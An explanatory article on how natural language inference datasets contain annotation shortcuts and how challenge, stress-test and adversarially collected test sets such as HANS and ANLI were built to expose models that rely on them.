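# Saturation of adversarial and robustness test sets in natural language inference

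## Natural language inference and the shortcuts in its data

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging a hypothesis against a premise that is taken as given. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. Researchers have long used the task to measure how well computers understand language. In 2018 several groups found that a system could guess many of the labels from surface features of the text, and researchers responded with test sets on which such guessing fails. Newer models have since raised the scores on many of those sets as well, in some cases to near the maximum. A test is saturated when the models under comparison all score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. What a near-maximum score shows about robustness, meaning correct behaviour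 when the wording or the situation changes, depends on what the test's makers set out to catch. They designed their tests in response to the way earlier NLI data was created.

The first example in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) comes from that earlier data. It pairs the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." with three hypotheses.

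| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | entailment | One woman and two men make three. |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | neutral | The premise gives no motive. |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | contradiction | People who sell things take money for them. |

A logician would object to the last row, since a seller who has not yet found a buyer takes no money, but NLI uses a looser standard. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) illustrates the differences. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", whatever the adjectives mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only given the meanings of the words. "Some students managed to pass the exam" merely suggests that some failed,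 yet an NLI dataset may well count that as entailment too, because the label records what typical readers take to follow, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou call "entailment by democracy".

NLI deliberately uses an everyday standard of inference. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guideline for a contest at the US standards institute, repeats the usual definition, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The guideline allows background knowledge. Work on strict logic has to distinguish itself from this tradition. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, borrows the NLI format but restricts itself to logical entailment. The everyday standard suits the study of ordinary language, but it also means that a model can lose points by being stricter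 than the people who labeled the data and, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out, gain points by copying the labelers' mistakes.

### How crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses

Until 2015, the main hand-labelled NLI sets held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three more: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

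Using two captions of the same photograph mostly settles whether the sentences describe the same event, which annotators must decide before they can label a contradiction. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. If annotators never assume a shared event, they will find almost no contradictions, but if they always assume one, they will label even unrelated sentences as contradictory, such as a report of a judge's appointment and a remark about lunch.

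Captions describe concrete scenes in short sentences, which limits what SNLI can test. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which appeared in draft in 2017 and in its published form in 2018. Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. In a writing task almost the same as SNLI's, 387 workers read lines of text and wrote three sentences for each: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test items come from those five, and the "mismatched" items come from the other five.

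In both corpora, the premise is existing text and the hypothesis is a sentence that a worker wrote to instructions. The average SNLI worker wrote around 230 hypotheses, and people who repeat a task that often develop habits. The quickest way to write a false caption is to negate something or to say that everyone is asleep, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. They note that the instructions did not guide workers towards less obvious sentences or offer a reward for them.

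Entailed and neutral hypotheses have their own cues. Entailed hypotheses use general words ("animal", "instrument") and vague quantities ("at least"), while neutral ones add a motive or modifier that the premise doesn't mention. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer. In SNLI their median length is nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues attribute some of these patterns to the instructions given to crowd workers. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", Bowman's team gave workers "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as an example of one that might be true. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the corpus, and purpose clauses became a sign of neutral. The hypotheses about the woman with the bamboo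 sticks also contain these cues, with "at least" in the entailed one, "to help provide" in the neutral one and "not" in the contradiction.

MNLI's greater variety of topics weakened the cues without removing them. Williams and colleagues found that 48% of the development pairs containing a negation were contradictions, compared with about a third of pairs overall. This imbalance is a flaw in the dataset even if every individual label is correct.

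### Guessing without the premise

To measure how much the hypotheses alone reveal about the labels, researchers use a hypothesis-only baseline. They train an ordinary text classifier to predict the label without the premise, then compare its score with that of always choosing the most frequent label. If the label depended on the relation between the two texts, the classifier should do little better than chance, which is about 33% with three balanced labels. Two groups ran this experiment independently in 2018.

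| Classifier | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Gururangan and colleagues: single words and word pairs | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues: neural sentence encoder | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

The second group's MNLI figures come from the development sets because the test labels were not public, but the two groups found the same thing. A system that cannot be doing inference can still correctly label about two thirds of SNLI and just over half of MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the experiment on MNLI with a basic word-count model and got 54.3%.

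A high hypothesis-only score can reflect knowledge about the world rather than careless writing. Poliak's group tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat always guessing the most frequent label on six. On one, whose hypotheses attribute properties to participants in an event, the model reached 86.6% and overtook the best published system. It did so partly by learning that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which a reader would also use. A model that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction has instead learned how a few thousand workers went about their task.

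To test whether full NLI systems, which see the premise, also rely on these cues, Gururangan's group split each test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"), then tested three leading systems of the time. The best of them scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI, the same system scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. These drops suggest that the system relied on the cues, but they are not clean evidence, because items with an obvious cue may also be easier for someone who reads both sentences properly. The system was also getting some information from the premise, since 72.7% is well above chance. The hard part still contains cues, too. With the contradictions containing "no" removed, most of the remaining hypotheses with "no" are entailed or neutral, so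 the word becomes a cue against contradiction.

The problem persists when a large language model (LLM) writes the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on three datasets built this way. Classifiers trained on one LLM's sentences also did much better on other LLMs' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the LLMs' writing shares some patterns.

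### Word overlap

A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect cues that depend on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The best known is word overlap. A worker who needs a true sentence can just delete a few words from the premise. According to Gururangan and colleagues, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. With the three labels equally common, a hypothesis made up only of premise words is entailed about 96% of the time.

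The rule that high word overlap between premise and hypothesis means entailment is still invalid. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the pair "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", where overlap leads to the right label. Swapping the two nouns in the premise keeps the overlap perfect but removes the entailment. In MNLI's training data, they counted 2,158 pairs that fit the overlap rule and 261 that break it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can handle them by adding a second crude rule about negation and keeping the first. McCoy's group also built a test set, HANS, from pairs on which overlap misleads.

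### Why training rewards a shortcut and the usual test misses it

A shortcut is a decision rule that often gives the right label in a dataset but is not a valid way to infer it, such as "nobody means contradiction" or "full overlap means entailment". The term comes from a wider literature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, and they find examples in image recognition, medical diagnosis and language.

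To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a dataset has only two labels, entailment and not entailment, and that 1,000 training pairs and two test sets of 100 pairs each divide as follows.

| All hypothesis words in the premise? | Correct label | Training pairs | Test pairs, same source | Test pairs, balanced on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | entailment | 450 | 45 | 25 |
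| yes | not entailment | 10 | 1 | 25 |
| no | entailment | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| no | not entailment | 490 | 49 | 25 |
| Score of the overlap rule | | 94% | 94% | 50% |
| Score of a perfect reader | | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training pairs. The overlap rule is right on 940 of them (450 plus 490), and a network can learn it early because it requires no grammar. Working out who did what to whom would let the model get at most 60 more pairs right. Only ten pairs show that full overlap can mislead, and the model can memorise those or handle them with another cue. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to learn the valid rule, which is harder to learn.

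The ordinary test set cannot show whether a model relies on the overlap rule, because it has the same proportions. A model that scores 94% on it may be following only that rule, or it may be judging inference competently and making six unrelated mistakes. The single pair in the second row is the only direct evidence of which is happening. In the last column, where overlap no longer predicts the label, the rule's accuracy drops to 50%.

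Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with images. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons using images in which each shape always appeared in certain corners. The network could have classified the training images, and new images of the same kind, by shape, size or position alone. It had learned position, which became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

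SNLI never puts the same photo caption in both the training and the test data, so a model cannot look up a premise. MNLI's mismatched items come from genres that are not in the training data. Yet the first group's hypothesis-only classifier scored less than two points lower on mismatched items than on matched ones, because the cues came from the writing assignment, which was the same for both.

### Three kinds of system

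In the 2018 experiments, researchers trained and tested each system on the same dataset. That is no longer the norm, and published NLI scores now come from three kinds of system.

A fine-tuned encoder is a network such as BERT or RoBERTa that is pretrained on large amounts of plain text and then trained further on labelled NLI pairs. It processes the premise and hypothesis together and scores each of the three labels. A prompted LLM usually has no training on the dataset. Instead, the tester describes the task in words and asks for one of the labels. A reasoning model is an LLM that generates intermediate steps before it answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran all three kinds on MNLI in 2026.

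| System | Kind | MNLI accuracy | Items and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | fine-tuned encoder | 87.8% | full matched development set; highest label score |
| OLMo 3 32B | prompted LLM | 89.3% | same set; most probable answer word |
| Mistral Large 3 | prompted LLM | 80.7% | sample of 2,000; written answer |
| Grok 4.7 | reasoning model | 71.8% | first 400 items; written answer after reasoning |

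In the table, a small encoder from 2019 scores sixteen points higher on MNLI than a 2026 reasoning model. Chance variation on 400 items is four or five points either way, too little to explain the gap. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model, the order reverses. Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9%, while a larger RoBERTa trained on ANLI itself averaged 56.1%. A more likely explanation is that the encoder was trained on nearly 400,000 examples of how MNLI's workers used the word "neutral", along with all their cues, while the reasoning model had only the instruction.

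The scoring method also affects results. Prompted LLMs tend to favour one answer whatever the input, especially when the input is unusual. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance when its answers were scored as given. Correcting for the favoured answer raised this to 49%.

The distinction between encoders and LLMs is also less clear than their names imply. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, fine-tuned an LLM of 0.8 billion parameters on SNLI's text and reached about 91.6%. When interpreting a score, a system's architecture matters less than whether it was trained on the dataset's own labelled pairs, because a system trained on those pairs learns the shortcuts along with the task.

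## Test sets that target a named shortcut

A challenge set is a test set on which a model that relies on a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. To build one, researchers state the shortcut precisely enough to predict what a model following it would answer, then write items for which that answer is wrong. They keep the items as ordinary as possible in every other way, so that the model has no other reason to fail. They then examine the pattern of its answers. A model that treats full word overlap as entailment should label almost every overlapping pair "entailment", getting the entailed pairs right and the others wrong, whereas a model that simply has trouble with the sentences should make mistakes on both kinds of pair.

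The method is older than neural NLI. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, traces it to the "test suites" of the 1990s, which covered grammatical phenomena systematically instead of sampling them from real text. The survey speculates that suites fell out of favour when researchers turned to large-scale scoring of statistical systems. Writing items to a template gives the researcher control over them but makes the sentences less natural. The NLI sets of 2018 and 2019 range from fully generated sentences to unchanged items selected from an existing test.

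### How HANS isolates word overlap

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three versions of the overlap rule, which they call heuristics.

| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | A pair where the rule works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. / The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. |
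| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. / Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. / The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. |

The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the overlap rule, because a complete clause is always an unbroken run of words and an unbroken run always consists of premise words. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in the sentence about the senator, but it isn't a clause there, because the subject of "danced" is the senator. McCoy's group kept the three sets of items separate by excluding hypotheses that are unbroken runs from the overlap set and hypotheses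 that are complete constituents from the subsequence set. A model that follows only the constituent rule should therefore fail only on the constituent items, while a model that follows the overlap rule should fail on all three sets.

MNLI's training data also supports the two narrower rules. The group counted 1,274 pairs that fit the subsequence rule and 72 that break it, and 1,004 that fit the constituent rule and 58 that break it. The broader counts include the narrower ones, so all of these pairs are among the 2,158 and 261 counted for the overlap rule. When the overlap rule applies, it is right 89% of the time, and each of the narrower rules is right about 95% of the time.

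For each heuristic, the group wrote five templates that produce entailed pairs and five that produce pairs that are not entailed. With 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, HANS has 30,000 items, half of them entailed. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". Filling the slots gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each template contains one grammatical construction, so researchers can examine the errors for each construction separately.

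Templates can introduce shortcuts of their own. If a template turned "The student read the book" into "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis using only the fact that books don't read. McCoy's group therefore used a core vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject of every verb, and manually checked the words they added to it.

They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction the test item depends on. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if its training data used "believe" only with a noun as its object. This control partly answers an objection that Geiger and colleagues raised in 2019 about such tests. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) recounts their objection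 that a test is unfair if the training data could not support the generalisation it requires. For instance, a model should not have to interpret a phrase like "near the lawyer" inside a subject if such phrases appeared only elsewhere in its training data. The control ensures that MNLI contains the verbs in the right constructions, but not that it contains enough pairs to show how those constructions affect entailment, so a failure on HANS may reflect a gap in MNLI as much as a weakness in the model.

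HANS has only two labels, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart. Strictly speaking, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, but many readers would take it to suggest that he did not. McCoy's group merged the two labels into "non-entailment". To score a three-label model, they took its highest-scoring label and then converted neutral or contradiction to non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities instead made little difference, since the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label. Because of the merger, HANS cannot show whether a model that correctly avoids "entailment" would choose correctly between neutral and contradiction.

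### What the 2019 models did on HANS

The group tested four systems trained on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words between the two sentences without information about their order. ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them along the branches of a grammatical tree. BERT scored highest of the four on MNLI. The last column of the table averages the six equal-sized parts of HANS, and the first row shows a hypothetical system that always gives the same answer.

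| System | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | about a third | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
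| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

The four systems behaved almost exactly like the imaginary system in the first row. The last column alone can't distinguish this from guessing, because a system that tossed a coin would also score 50% overall, but with about 50% in each of the six parts. Higher overall scores are ambiguous too. A score of 75% could mean 75% on both halves, or 100% on the entailed half and 50% on the other. A HANS score is therefore hard to interpret without separate figures for the two labels.

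Sentence difficulty does not explain the pattern, since crowdworkers also made errors on HANS but made them about equally often on both labels. The systems did not answer "entailment" to every pair either, or they could not have scored 67% to 84% on MNLI. Something about the HANS pairs led to that answer, and word overlap is the obvious candidate. The HANS results alone cannot confirm this, because every hypothesis consists of premise words and there are no low-overlap pairs for comparison. McCoy's group therefore describe the results as consistent with the use of the heuristics.

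BERT's scores on single constructions are more uneven. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time, but it never rejected "The lawyer danced", which doesn't follow either. It scored 39% on pairs whose first sentence lists two nouns after the verb, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", although earlier work had found that BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy's group concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information and that training on MNLI had not taught it to use that information for inference.

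The 0% came from a single trained copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Other weaknesses hardly varied. No copy scored above 4% on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers", and none exceeded 14% on the non-entailed subsequence items as a whole. The 0% on swaps was therefore an unlucky run and does not show that BERT cannot handle them, although its failure on passives was a stable result of this training.

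Later studies have found much the same result. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), ten fine-tuned copies of BERT averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the items, which implies about 97% accuracy on the entailed half and 7% on the other. A fine-tuned BERT in *UNMASK* (2026) scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three non-entailed parts, and 52.4% overall. Both results are for an old encoder trained on MNLI. GPT-4o, a prompted LLM that is also now old, scored 82% in the 2025 experiments.

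### Stress tests made by altering existing items

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues sampled 100 errors on matched items from the best MNLI system among those that encode each sentence separately, and sorted them by likely cause. Word overlap accounted for 29%, negation for 13% and missing world knowledge for 12%, while 26% had no evident cause. They then wrote programs to generate large tests for six of the causes.

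The tests fall into three classes. Competence tests require a skill, distraction tests add irrelevant material, and the noise test adds typing errors. The last column below gives the lowest and highest accuracy among six systems from 2017 and 2018. These systems had scored between 63.5% and 74.2% on the matched MNLI development set.

| Test | Class | How the group made the items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
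| Antonymy | competence | replaced a word with its opposite ("I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story") | 6–36% |
| Numerical reasoning | competence | changed a number in a sentence from an algebra problem, or added "more than" or "less than" | 21–31% |
| Word overlap | distraction | added "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47–58% |
| Negation | distraction | added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 40–52% |
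| Length mismatch | distraction | added "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48–64% |
| Spelling | noise | swapped two letters of a hypothesis word, or replaced one with its keyboard neighbour | 51–68% |

The distraction tests use "and" to join a tautology, a statement that is true in every situation, to a sentence, which leaves the sentence's truth conditions unchanged. If a premise *p* entails a hypothesis *h*, it also entails "*h* and true is true", and the contradiction and neutral labels are preserved in the same way. The group could therefore convert the entire MNLI development set without labelling it again. Because the resulting sentences are unnatural, the group checked that people could still do the task. Their annotators' labels matched the original ones on 91% of a sample of word-overlap items and 85% of length-mismatch items.

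The word-overlap test adds words that lower the overlap between the sentences, so a model that uses overlap as a sign of entailment should mislabel true entailments as neutral. In five of the six systems, false "neutral" answers made up 33–39% of all errors on MNLI and 74–86% on this test. The test complements HANS, where overlap is complete and the predicted error is a false "entailment".

The negation test added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. A system that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction should then have given more false "contradiction" answers. Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average, but Naik and colleagues found no increase in false contradictions. The new errors were again false "neutral" answers. The added clause seems to have caused them by introducing words that the premise lacked, as "and true is true" had. The test therefore provides little evidence about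 whether systems use the negation shortcut.

Low scores on the competence tests are similarly ambiguous. Replacing one word with its opposite leaves the two sentences nearly identical, and on average 86% of the errors on the matched antonymy items were "entailment" answers. The systems may not have learned the antonyms, or they may have learned them and still relied on word overlap. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst system handled correctly, 90% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of the pairs that both got wrong.

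High scores on the antonymy and numerical tests would be even less informative. The correct label for every antonymy item is contradiction, so a system that always gave that answer would score 100%. For the numerical test, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, wrote three rules that check only whether "more than" or "less than" occurs in the premise, the hypothesis or neither. The rules do no arithmetic but label 82% of the items correctly. They work because the program that generated the items introduced a pattern, so a test for one shortcut contained another.

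Liu's group found this while studying the wider question of whether a low score on a challenge set reflects a limit of the model or a gap in its training data. They took systems trained on MNLI, trained them a little further on items from a stress test, and measured them again on MNLI and the rest of the stress test. If a few examples fix the problem and the MNLI score doesn't drop, the original training data probably lacked something the model could easily learn. If the examples don't help, the weakness is more likely in the model.

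Training ESIM on 100 extra examples closed more than 90% of the gap on the word-overlap and negation tests without harming its MNLI score. The extra training hardly helped on spelling errors or length mismatch, even though the length gap was only 2.5 points to begin with. On the numerical test, 100 examples closed the entire gap but substantially lowered the MNLI score. Because 100 sentence pairs are too few to teach quantitative reasoning, this result prompted a search for simple rules that could solve the test.

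A quick fix can also be superficial. Naik et al. retrained a basic model on a copy of MNLI with "and false is not true" added to the training pairs. On matched items, its score on the negation test rose from 51% to 69%, close to its score on ordinary MNLI. It scored only 49% when they replaced the clause with "green is not red", because it had learned to disregard only the original phrase.

The distraction and noise tests can detect whether particular irrelevant changes disturb a model, and the type of error partly indicates why. Each distraction test uses the same few words throughout, so a model can pass by learning to ignore those words and still be just as sensitive to others.

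### One-word substitutions

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested knowledge of word meanings with premises and hypotheses that overlap almost completely. They took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced one word or short phrase in each to make a hypothesis. A synonym or more general word should give an entailment ("very sad" to "very unhappy"), and a word that excludes the original should give a contradiction ("saxophone" to "electric guitar"). Every replacement word appears in SNLI's training data, so failures could not be due to unseen words. Three crowdworkers checked each pair, and the researchers discarded any pair that at least one worker found incorrect or ungrammatical.

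The contradictions depend on SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. A man holding a saxophone might also be holding an electric guitar, so the contradiction label is correct only on the assumption that the premise would have mentioned the guitar. A model not trained on SNLI could reasonably answer "neutral".

The finished set has 8,193 items: 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral. All systems in the results below were trained on SNLI except the WordNet lookup, which only checks how the two words are related in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary. KIM is a version of ESIM that also uses information from WordNet.

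| System | SNLI test | One-word substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 33.0% | 87.4% |
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet lookup | – | 85.8% |

Adding dictionary information to ESIM, as KIM does, raised the score by less than one point on SNLI's own test but by 18 points on the substitutions. ESIM evidently lacked information about how many of the substituted words relate to the words they replaced, and this gap had little effect on its SNLI score.

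The results by topic fit this explanation. ESIM got 96% of colour substitutions right, but only 25% of those involving countries, 21% of those involving ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th", and 3% of those involving planets, which SNLI's photo captions rarely mention. Its accuracy also depended on how often the training set had contradictions with the original word in one sentence and its replacement in the other.

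| Earlier contradictions with the same two words | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

So ESIM could learn that two words exclude each other, but largely one pair at a time. It scored 99.7% on synonyms, but Glockner and colleagues doubt that it recognised them as synonyms, since a system that predicts entailment whenever two sentences are nearly identical would also get them right.

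As the first row of the results table shows, always answering "contradiction" would have beaten every system the group tested, including the one that looks words up. The set is good at exposing a model that overlooks the changed word, but poor at exposing one that notices the change and assumes a contradiction, because that assumption is wrong on only about one item in eight. As with HANS, the remedy is to report scores for each label separately and check whether a model that scores high on the contradictions also scores high on the synonyms. Glockner and colleagues warn that, because the set is skewed towards contradiction, it should only supplement SNLI's own test set and never be used as training data.

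### The hard part of SNLI

Gururangan and colleagues built their "hard" subset from the existing SNLI test items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, about a third of the test set. Their best system scored about 21 points lower on the hard items than on the easy ones, and other systems showed similar gaps. ESIM scored 92.6% on easy items and 71.3% on hard ones, and Decomposable Attention scored 92.4% and 69.4%.

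When test items are selected from existing data, crowdworkers wrote every sentence, so there are no tautologies or odd template English to confuse a model. But selection gives less control over the shortcut, which is whatever mixture of cues one classifier learned. It is therefore impossible to tell which cue misled a model on a given item, and a different classifier would select different items.

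The hard items can also contain cues that depend on both sentences, which a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this first with an artificial dataset. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that neither word alone indicated the label but the two together determined it. Using only the code words, a classifier that sees one sentence can do no better than chance, while one that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

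They then looked for a milder version of the same thing in SNLI. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that had been "hard" for the hypothesis-only version. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The classifier correctly predicted contradiction, presumably because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. No reader would infer anything from that one noun. A model could therefore do well on part of the hard subset by using shortcuts that link the two sentences.

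A more direct way to test whether a model overrides the cues in a hypothesis is to keep the hypothesis and change the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger selected SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox through a green field, which is a contradiction, and the new one has her riding it across the Sahara. Because the hypothesis is unchanged, any cues in it still point to the old label.

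They made 50 such edits for each of the six possible changes of label and tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six changes. A model that had learned only the hypothesis cues would have failed nearly all of the edits, so a strong hypothesis-only baseline shows only that a model could neglect the premise. RoBERTa scored 42% on the sixth change, from neutral to entailment, perhaps because the motives and details typical of neutral hypotheses still led it to predict neutral.

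## Test sets written to fool a particular model

A challenge set can catch only the shortcuts its designers have thought of. HANS, for instance, cannot reveal that a model is bad with dates. In adversarial collection, researchers pick a model, gather candidate items, and keep those that the model gets wrong and people get right. They don't need a theory of what is wrong with the model, so the test can expose weaknesses that nobody predicted. However, a wrong answer no longer points to a particular cause, and the items are certain to be hard only for the model used to select them.

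In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the best-known NLI test set of this kind, usually called ANLI. They collected examples in three rounds and strengthened the model after each one.

### How one round worked

The writers and checkers were workers on Mechanical Turk. A round had five steps.

1. A writer received a short passage, which served as the premise, and a target label. The instructions described the three labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither of the two.
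2. The writer composed a hypothesis that fitted the target label but might lead the model to choose another.
3. The model answered at once, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again with the same passage, up to 5 times in round 1 and 10 times in later rounds. If it chose another label, the writer explained why it might have failed.
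4. Two other workers labelled each hypothesis that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer, the item counted as a verified error. If only one did, a third worker broke the tie. If the checkers agreed with each other on a different label, their label replaced the writer's and the item could go only into the training data. The researchers discarded items without any agreement.
5. The researchers trained a new model on the enlarged training data and began the next round against it.

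One item from round 2 began with a Wikipedia passage about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The target label was entailment, and the writer submitted "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The model predicted contradiction, perhaps because one thing can't normally have two ages. The writer explained that there were two films and that the year was 2019. Both checkers chose entailment, and the item went into the development set. Other verified errors from round 2 went into the training data for the round 3 model.

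Some items needed a third checker to break a tie. Another passage in round 2 contrasts melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged ones. The writer was given contradiction as the target label and wrote the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat. The model predicted entailment. The first checker chose contradiction and the second chose neutral. The third chose contradiction, so the item stayed in.

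The development and test sets contain only verified errors. The training data also includes the failed attempts, which nobody checked. These make up most of the training data, because the models gave the target label for more than 80% of all hypotheses.

### Three rounds against stronger models

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | several copies of RoBERTa-Large, one picked at random each turn | several copies of RoBERTa-Large, retrained |
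| Its NLI training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER (a fact-checking set recast as NLI), round 1 | the same plus round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles, an older NLI contest |
| Training / development / test items | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Hypotheses the model got wrong, before checking | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
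| Hypotheses the model got wrong, after checking | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
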